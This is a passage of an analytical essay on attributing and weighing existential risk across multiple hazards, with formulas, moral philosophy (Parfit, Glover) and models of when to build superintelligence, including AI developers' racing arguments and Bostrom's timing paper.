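The Shapley value is also a bad guide for deciding what to do. Suppose one company can either withdraw its machine or, at the same cost, fund research that cuts the risk from each machine to 60%. Withdrawing lowers total risk by 9 points, from 99% to 90%, while the research lowers it by 15, to 84%. A director who used the Shapley value to credit withdrawal with removing 49.5 points would choose it, leaving humanity a 10% chance of survival instead of 16%.

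Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the same objection to equal shares. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, for an equal share of 20 lives, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Joining would be a mistake, because the miners will be saved anyway and the ten would die. In a second case, only four people are available, and one of them could leave to save 50 others. That person's equal share of the miners is 25 lives, but if they left, all 100 would die. Since the rescuers are interchangeable, these equal shares are also their Shapley values.

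### When the shares of a disease exceed 100%

In epidemiology, an exposure's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. Pearce and Greenland (2022) illustrate these fractions using two causes of lung cancer. The table gives the number of cases per 1,000 people over ten years.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 5 |
| Smokers | 10 | 35 |

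Among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, which the paper misprints as 61%). The two fractions sum to 157% because 21 of the cases need both exposures and are counted in each fraction.

The two machines show the opposite pattern. Each has an attributable fraction of 9 out of 99, or about 9%, because the futures in which both are fatal count toward neither. Epidemiologists treat a case that either exposure would have caused as a form of antagonism, since once one exposure has caused it, the other can't. Fractions that sum to more than 100% therefore suggest that the causes often act only in combination. A sum below 100% may mean that either cause would often have been enough, or that some cases have other causes.

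But a sum of exactly 100% doesn't show that each cause acted separately. Pearce and Greenland describe two people, one of whom falls ill after either of two exposures and the other only after both. If both people have had both exposures, removing either exposure prevents one of the two cases. Each exposure's fraction is therefore 50%, just as it would be if each had caused one case by itself.

To estimate what removing several exposures would achieve, researchers often combine their fractions, f₁ to fₙ, with the formula

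combined fraction = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

The Pardee Center's *Multiple Risk Factors*, a help page for a forecasting model, explains how to combine the fractions of a disease attributable to different factors. If a fraction f is attributable to one factor, 1 − f is not, and multiplying these remainders gives the share not attributable to any of the factors. Two factors with fractions of 50% and 30% would leave 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of cases, so together they would account for 65%. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* uses the same two fractions to warn against adding them and concluding that the other 20% of deaths have unexplained causes.

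*A comparison of approaches for estimating combined population attributable risks* (Ruan, Walter and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula is correct if people's exposures are independent and the relative risks multiply. For example, relative risks multiply if one exposure makes a disease 5 times as likely, another makes it 10 times as likely, and both together make it 50 times as likely. The formula can also be right when these conditions fail, but in simulations even slight violations sometimes made its estimate much too high or too low.

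In the lung cancer example, both exposures together multiply the risk by 35 instead of 50, but the formula is still close. It gives 96%, and removing both exposures would prevent 97% of cases. For the two machines it gives 17%, although removing both would prevent every catastrophe. The machines' relative risks are far from multiplying, since the first raises the risk from zero to 90% and the second raises it only from 90% to 99%. The formula looks like the one for combining independent hazards, but it multiplies shares of the harm rather than chances of survival.

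### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of causation, distinguishes two things people might mean when they ask how far a hazard is to blame. The probability of necessity applies when the hazard was present and a catastrophe happened. It is the chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without the hazard. The probability of sufficiency applies when the hazard was absent and humanity survived. It is the chance that the hazard would have caused a catastrophe if it had been present. If P is the total risk with the hazard and B is the risk without it, then

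probability of necessity = (P − B) / P

probability of sufficiency = (P − B) / (1 − B)

In the running example, the new hazard has a 5.3% probability of necessity (5 divided by 95) and a 50% probability of sufficiency (5 divided by 10). For each of the two machines, the figures are 9.1% and 90%. A company's lawyers would quote the probability of necessity because it makes the company look less responsible, while its critics would quote the probability of sufficiency.

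Both formulas need two assumptions. First, P and B must describe the same world with and without the hazard. An analyst who compared countries that built a weapon with countries that didn't might be measuring the recklessness of their governments. Second, the hazard must never prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the other dangers would cause a catastrophe in 90 of 100 possible futures, and the new hazard would cause one in all ten of the rest but prevent one in five of the 90. Total risk is still 95%, but the probability of necessity is now 10.5% and the probability of sufficiency is 100%. If we know only that total risk is 90% without the hazard and 95% with it, the probability of necessity could be anything from 5.3% to 10.5% and the probability of sufficiency anything from 50% to 100%.

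Neither formula requires the hazards to be independent, but the second, which is the same as Abbott's formula, gives a hazard's standalone risk only if they are.

### Harm that people do together

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which is a test of necessity. In Parfit's best-known example of this test's limits, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made any difference, so on a strict reading neither harmed the victim.

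Parfit accepts that neither agent individually harmed the victim but rejects the conclusion that neither did wrong. He argues that an act that harms nobody can be wrong "because it is one of a set of acts that together harm ...".

This principle needs a rule about who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is plainly innocent. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. When each machine alone would be fatal, that group is the two companies. The rule is less helpful if a harm needs any two of three contributors and all three take part, because any pair could have prevented it, so there is no single smallest group.

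Unlike the gunmen, each company knows only that the other's machine may be fatal, so its own machine adds 9 percentage points of risk. In a world of eight billion people, that is equivalent to 720 million expected deaths. Parfit argues that even tiny chances matter when the stakes are this high, and gives the example of an engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear disaster. We can therefore condemn each company for the risk it adds, without a theory of group wrongdoing.

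A theory of that kind matters much more when there are ten such companies. Each machine then raises the probability of extinction by only about nine in ten billion, because the other nine are almost certain to destroy humanity anyway. If only individual effects count, each company has done something comparable to causing about seven deaths in a population of eight billion, even though together the companies have made everyone's death virtually certain.

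Parfit later changed his mind about the principle. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. The draft separates what would be right if people knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what they have reason to believe. In the first sense, the gunmen together act wrongly although neither does so individually. The second sense is the one that should guide decisions and blame, and in this sense each gunman can be wrong on his own account:

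- If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his shot would kill a man who would otherwise live.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing.
- If they made no agreement, holding fire could do no harm, and it would save the victim if the other man held fire too. Each should therefore hold fire if there is the slightest chance that the other will.

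The case is difficult when each man is certain that the other will shoot. Parfit looks at their motives, which may deserve blame even though neither man's act makes the outcome worse. The draft also notes that refraining often requires a sacrifice, as does voting for a party that is sure to lose. If only one person makes the sacrifice, the outcome is slightly worse than if nobody does, so the people involved need some way to coordinate.

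Kagan (2011) explains why such cases trouble consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The results are bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference whether any particular person does it. Everyone could then follow the theory and still produce a disaster together.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In the essay's main example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover almost anything, including contract killing, since someone else would always be willing to do it.

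Some versions of the excuse are bad arithmetic. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the total harm. The same rule, applied to two identical machines, would give each company 49.5 points, its Shapley value.

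Glover limits the rule to harms that grow by degrees. It doesn't apply to an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. A second machine that would be fatal in a future the first has already ruined is more like the extra vote than the stolen bean.

Glover is unconvinced by the reply people often give the scientist, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a proper description of the act must include the fact that someone else would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such jobs when others were ready to take them, and the answer is again that it would make no difference. Leaving out other people's behaviour can be disastrous, since a country that disarmed because it thought everyone ought to might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

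Another answer appeals to personal integrity. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident writer, said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who follow this principle but objects that their refusal to take part in wrongdoing may leave others worse off. The principle also relies on the disputed idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

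Glover thinks the most promising reply is to look at all the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful, and a refusal on principle may make such work less respectable among colleagues. A scientist who accepts it, planning to work slowly, must lie constantly and may become less honest in the rest of life. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence, and the selling spreads.

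Such effects usually count against taking the job, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, says Glover's view implies that an act that would really make no difference is not wrong. It adds that people who care about fairness can still object, because they may think it unfair to benefit from others' restraint even if nobody is worse off.

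### The argument among AI developers

AI companies make two versions of the argument, with different implications. One is that stopping alone would achieve nothing because rivals would build the same systems, and the other is that it would make things worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the second claim. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

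Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a simpler reason from an Anthropic executive, who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators acted.

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, then quit the industry in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that both companies are "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the terms of Parfit's first account, this accuses the companies of a wrong they commit together. If he is right, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

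The companies can reply that a collective wrong needs a collective remedy. Anthropic's policy recommends outside oversight of every leading developer and includes some commitments that apply only if competitors behave similarly. Parfit would count this in their favour only up to a point. *Reasons and Persons* argues that someone who has done the best they could alone may still have done wrong if they could have persuaded a group to do better. A developer that relies on the argument therefore takes on a duty to seek an agreement, and critics can fairly ask how hard it has tried.

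### Whether the other developers would carry on unchanged

The claim that stopping alone would achieve little depends on how the other developers would react. For the two machines, each with a 90% risk, the effect of one company's withdrawal ranges widely:

| Other company's reaction | Total risk | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes more reckless, raising its risk to 95% | 95% | 4 |
| Carries on unchanged | 90% | 9 |
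| Takes more care, lowering its risk to 70% | 70% | 29 |
| Withdraws too | 0% | 99 |

If there is a 10% chance that the other company would follow, and it would otherwise carry on unchanged, the expected reduction in risk doubles from 9 percentage points to 18. Withdrawal would increase the overall risk only if it raised the other machine's risk above 99%.

Anthropic's version of the argument is more plausible when there are more developers and each is less dangerous. Five independent developers that each pose a 5% risk produce a total risk of 22.6%. If one withdrew and the risk from each of the other four rose above 6.2%, the total would be higher than before. A careful developer whose safety research and example kept its rivals from becoming that much more dangerous would be right to stay. But this defence assumes that the developer's conduct affects its rivals, so the developer can't also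 claim that they would behave the same whatever it did.

The companies' statements suggest that each one's conduct affects the others'. Anthropic's policy includes setting an example as one way to improve safety across the industry, and its conditional commitments mean that rivals' restraint could change what it does. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would harm them too much. If Benton is right, each company that races gives the others a reason to race, so its contribution to total risk includes some of theirs.

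GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also predicts that Anthropic's policy change will affect what other companies do next. GovAI hopes they will copy the new risk reports, but fears they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. These are forecasts, and nobody has seen how rivals would respond if a leading developer stopped. They might react strongly to a competitor that speeds up and hardly at all to one that slows down, or they might hire its staff and take over its customers.

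There is better evidence about individual employees, who are in much the same position as Glover's scientist. When Coxon resigned with a warning, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Benton had already left the company but wrote about it sooner because of Coxon. A month later, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies. This looks like the start of one of Glover's spirals, although the effect on what people say is clearer than the effect on how fast the companies work. Departures could also leave less careful people in charge, which is a reason for some employees to stay.

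People who profit from a project are poor judges of whether it would go ahead without them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes years of motivated reasoning, including a belief that others would fix any catastrophic risks in time. A developer who says others would build the same systems anyway also relies on a convenient guess about other people.

Conditional promises can make the guess unnecessary. If each of the two companies would stop once it was confident that the other would, they could remove both machines, and total risk would fall by 99 percentage points. Parfit discusses agreements in which each person promises to act well if everyone else makes the same promise, and warns that unanimity is hard to reach in large groups. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, which should make agreement easier. But Anthropic's conditional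 commitments apply only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, so the commitments will have little effect until someone can check what those developers are doing.

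## Weighing a danger that could also remove other dangers

Some people would want all AI developers to carry on even if each could check that the others had stopped. They accept that advanced AI might destroy humanity's future, but they think humanity would probably perish without it.

This reasoning often mixes two claims. One is that AI adds little risk because the background risk is already high. The other is that AI would lower the background risk by protecting humanity from other dangers. Only a reduction in the other dangers can make total risk fall.

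Suppose the new hazard in the running example is AI. Building AI lowers the chance of survival from 10% to 5% if the other dangers stay the same, but raises it to 50% if safe AI would eliminate them all. Anyone who wants to build AI because the world is already in danger therefore has to show that AI would remove much of that danger.

### Acting now or waiting

Many people who want to delay AI don't want to do without it forever, so it is more useful to compare building it now with building it later. Let s be the risk of catastrophe from building AI now, and s′ the lower risk after a period of safety work. Let b be the risk that some other danger causes a catastrophe during the wait. If safe AI would end all other dangers, then

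chance of survival if humanity acts now = 1 − s

chance of survival if humanity waits = (1 − b)(1 − s′)

The second line has two factors because humanity would have to survive the wait and then the technology. If waiting would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, the results are:

| Other risk during the wait (b) | Survival if humanity acts now | Survival if humanity waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% |
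| 5% | 80% | 85.5% |
| 11.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 80% | 76.5% |

Acting now and waiting are equally good when b equals (s − s′) / (1 − s′), which is 11.1% here. This figure covers only the wait, so a high risk over the whole century may not be a reason to hurry. If the wait lasts ten years and the background risk is constant, acting now is better only if that risk exceeds 69% per century.

Safe AI might remove only some of the other dangers. Let c be the part of b that would remain if humanity already had the technology. Acting now then leaves a survival chance of (1 − s)(1 − c). Dangers that come after the wait don't affect the comparison, because by then humanity has the same technology either way. With b at 15%, the results are:

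| Other risk that AI would leave in place (c) | Survival if humanity acts now | Survival if humanity waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 76.5% |
| 4.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 7.5% | 74% | 76.5% |
| 15% | 68% | 76.5% |

AI would have to remove about 71% of the other risk to justify acting now. If it would remove none, waiting is better no matter how high the other risk is, because the other dangers reduce the chance of survival by the same proportion whether we act now or wait.

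The formula also needs the right value of s′, the risk from AI in futures where humanity has survived the wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that success on one major challenge tends to correlate with success on others. If so, a civilization that survives the wait is more likely than average to handle AI well, which makes waiting slightly better than separate estimates of b and s′ would suggest.

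### How long to wait

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when humanity should stop waiting. At any moment, another year of safety work raises the chance that AI will prove safe, but humanity has to survive the year to benefit. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that chance rises by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard rate. If the background rate is a constant h and the risk from AI falls exponentially at a rate k, humanity should build AI once the risk has fallen to

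h / (h + k)

In Binder's example, the background rate is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Humanity should wait until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If that risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years and the chance of survival is 96%, compared with 80% for acting at once.

Binder points out that if the background rate never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually build AI however dangerous it is. Without AI, a catastrophe from some other source is certain sooner or later, so any chance of escape is better than none. This conclusion doesn't hold if the other dangers would fade by themselves, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts, because never building AI might then be the safest choice.

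Governments and companies may accept more risk than humanity should, because they can perish in ways that humanity would survive. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch an AI once the risk from it fell to about 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 20% to 5% might lead that government to launch immediately, whereas a more patient developer would have waited until the risk was below 1%.

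### McAleese's estimates

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimated that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each year of safety research might lower that risk by one percentage point, so it would take about 50 years to bring it close to zero.

The essay compares this with Ord's estimates for dangers that accumulate over time, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. Together these add about 0.003% of existential risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain in AI safety. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could delay AI for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. At that rate, the total would be about 3%.

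Other new technologies are a bigger concern. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and similar man-made dangers carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, not far below the 10% for AI. McAleese considers them the best argument for building AI sooner. If AI came first and proved safe, it could help humanity handle the rest, but if it came last, humanity would face the others without its help and then face AI too. But building AI sooner leaves less time to make it safe. McAleese therefore prefers to slow down the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development.

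Only the risk during the delay counts, so the similarity between 8% and 10% matters less than it seems to. Even if the whole 8% fell within the next ten years, waiting while the risk from AI dropped from 50% to 40% would give a 55% chance of survival (92% × 60%), compared with 50% for acting at once.

McAleese concludes that a year's delay increases total risk if it adds more than about one percentage point of risk from dangers other than AI. This is correct when the risk from AI is close to zero, but when that risk is 50%, the threshold is nearly two points, because AI would have destroyed half of the futures lost to other dangers during that year anyway. A high risk from AI therefore reduces how much humanity can lose by waiting.

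A reviewer quoted in the online discussion of McAleese's essay doubted that risk would fall in a straight line, since cutting it from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. McAleese had assumed that a growing number of researchers, doing more relevant work as AI approached, would offset the increasing difficulty. He later added a version in which the risk falls exponentially. If the gains do shrink, waiting is worthwhile at first but not later, as in Binder's model.

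The reviewer also questioned whether aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, would end every other existential risk. McAleese replied that this is almost true by definition, because such an AI would not be a threat itself and would be powerful enough to deal with others. But an AI powerful enough to prevent a war might not be permitted to. Another commenter suggested that governments whose interests conflicted with the AI's might go to war against it, especially if it was only moderately more capable than people.

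### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers what is best for the people alive today and favors building superintelligence much sooner. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

The paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

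(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while AI becomes safer. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ the chance with it (0.07%), and k the rate at which the risk from AI falls. This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, but with the chance that a person dies in place of the chance that humanity does. The formula gives these waiting times:

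| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 95% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 21 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is very high and the technology becomes safer slowly, but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If progress is slower than that, deaths during the wait can outweigh the gain in safety. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

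In later versions of the model, people who care less about the distant future, or who value extra years less as their lives get longer, should usually wait longer before launching superintelligence. If life after the launch would also be much better, they should usually launch sooner. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority would favour launching sooner.

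Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the work. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test how dangerous the system is, they should use the results to choose when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

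### Why humanity can wait longer than its members

Without a medical revolution, the chance that anyone now living will be alive in 150 years is practically zero, so AI can hardly lower it. But Ord's estimates put humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over the next century, leaving AI aside, at about 91%, so AI could lower it by up to 91 percentage points. Everyone alive today could die of old age without an existential catastrophe, because their descendants would carry on. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related point that, for people who care about their descendants, having children can make up for some of the risk of their own death, but not for the risk of extinction.

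Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. But the two are very different for humanity, because if 97% of eight billion people died, the remaining 240 million might rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

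The next table shows the conflict when the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. It uses Bostrom's figures for individual deaths and Binder's background rate of 0.1% a year for humanity.

| Launch date | Risk from AI at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9 years | 32% | 774 years | 68% |
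| In 22 years | 16% | 694 years | 82% |
| In 50 years | 4% | 414 years | 91% |

People who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch in nine years. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tried a version in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations, and found that this changed the results a great deal. In this example, that sacrifice would extend the wait to about 22 years and halve the risk from AI.

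Other critics object that living people want more than a long life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that most people would not accept even a small risk of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This is a particular problem for the comparison with surgery, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent.

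Several readers in the discussion thought the paper ignored outcomes worse than death. For example, very long lives might be terrible if a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever. Some also wanted Bostrom to estimate how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence. The paper shows that such a breakthrough would justify longer waits but gives no probability for it.

Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse that view all things considered. He had planned to analyse the timing that minimizes existential risk as well, but left it for future work. He also argued that governments already give much more weight to their present citizens than to future generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity goes extinct.

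Concern for people now alive can also justify spending on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be worthwhile in most of the cases considered, even with no weight on future generations. This spending could make AI safer sooner and shorten everyone's wait.

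### What a delay would cost and what it might buy

The case for building superintelligence quickly is weakest if little else threatens humanity over the next few decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario in which AI causes human extinction, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan relies on the major powers agreeing to slow down and verify each other's compliance. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the extra time would go toward making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible.

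Suppose such a plan delayed superintelligence by ten years, and that building it immediately would carry a 20% risk. On Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI have a combined risk of about 0.9% per decade, so the delay would improve humanity's chances if it reduced the risk from AI to below 19.3%. If the other dangers instead carried a risk of 2% a year, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 2%. In either case, people now alive would lose much more from the delay, because about 620 million people would die in those ten years at the present rate, and safe superintelligence might have saved many of them.

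The background risk during the delay could be higher than Ord's figures suggest. Bostrom notes that AI systems short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. But a delay doesn't add all of that risk. If superintelligence would take five years to bring such weapons under control, for example, humanity would face those five years of risk whether superintelligence arrived early or late.

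It is also uncertain whether a delay would make AI much safer. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Research might move to less careful developers, secret projects or the military.
- Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended.
- A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept one when it would do more good.
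- Governments might use the machinery for enforcing a pause to control their citizens.
- A temporary ban might become permanent.

McAleese has a related worry, that cheaper computers would let more groups build superintelligence, including groups too small to afford safety research. If problems like these raised the risk from 20% to 25%, a delay would lower the chance of survival from 80% to 75%, even with no background risk.

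The danger depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using its lead to take more care, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so this pause would be short. An international ban could last much longer and leave fewer places where research could continue, but it would be harder to end. These mechanisms are plausible, but their effects haven't been measured, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each one is. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

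### Dangers that come with great potential

Minimizing total risk may not be the right aim even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future. According to the EA Forum entry, which follows Ord, total risk leaves out the greater potential that some dangers, such as AI, also bring.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival if nobody ever builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance if someone builds it now. If a future with safe superintelligence is worth twice as much as one without it, building it now has an expected value of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for never building it. Building it would then be worthwhile even though it raises the total risk from 20% to 50%.

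That is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but not necessarily soon. If waiting would raise the chance of surviving both the wait and the technology to 66.5%, the expected value of waiting would be 1.33. The greater potential doubles the value of success whether it comes early or late, so it can't make an early launch better than a late one.

A delay postpones the benefits. If humanity's future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses ten years of it, while reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains ten million years on average. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity safer. But if the future would last only 1,000 years on average, as Thorstad's pessimistic assumptions might imply, the same reduction would gain ten years, so the delay would achieve nothing overall.

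Some defenders of faster progress reject calculations of this kind. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that nobody can predict effects over such long periods, so those effects deserve less weight than benefits in the coming decades. This is a serious objection to figures like ten million years, but it is less persuasive against the case for avoiding extinction, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

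*The standard case for delaying AI* replies differently, arguing that AI systems that took control and built an advanced civilization of their own might create enormous value, even though humans no longer played the central role. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nothing comparable. Someone who accepts this should treat an AI takeover as less bad than extinction from other causes, which strengthens the case for building AI before those causes strike. But the argument works only if the AI systems' lives or achievements would matter morally. Otherwise, a takeover would be as great a loss as the asteroid.
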